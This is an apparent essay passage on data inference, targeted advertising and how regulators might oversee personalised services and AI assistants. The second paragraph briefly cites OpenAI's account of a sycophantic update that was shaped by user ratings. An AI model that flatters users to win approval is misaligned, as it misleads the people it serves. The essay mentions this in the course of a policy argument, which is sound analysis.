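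Some of the evidence supports ITIF. Netflix's recommendations seem mostly to help people find titles that suit them, and participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were generally comfortable with inferences that improved their own conversations. A general ban on inference would remove these benefits.

ITIF's argument from popularity is weaker. It treats the continued use of personalised services as a sign that their benefits outweigh people's worries about privacy. But people can use a feed for longer without valuing the extra time, and most can't tell what a text reveals about them, so their use of a service is weak evidence that they accept its inferences. The freedom to ignore a recommendation is also worth less to someone who doesn't know that a sponsor paid for it.

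A requirement to prove harm would also favour the companies, because they hold the evidence. Outside researchers can rarely get the logs they need, and even OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update did not show how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy. If regulators had to wait for proof, they would need a right to see the companies' logs and experiments, or many harms would go undetected.

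A rule about use, such as the DSA's ban on advertising based on sensitive data, still lets a system infer a pregnancy in order to give better advice, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular advertisement did damage. It also fits the objections to advertising that users raised in the study by Monteiro and colleagues. Such a rule is easiest to enforce when targeting is a separate step that an inspector can examine. When an assistant works a sales pitch into its answer, an inspector would have to run the same conversation with and without the sponsor, and with and without the personal fact, and compare the replies.
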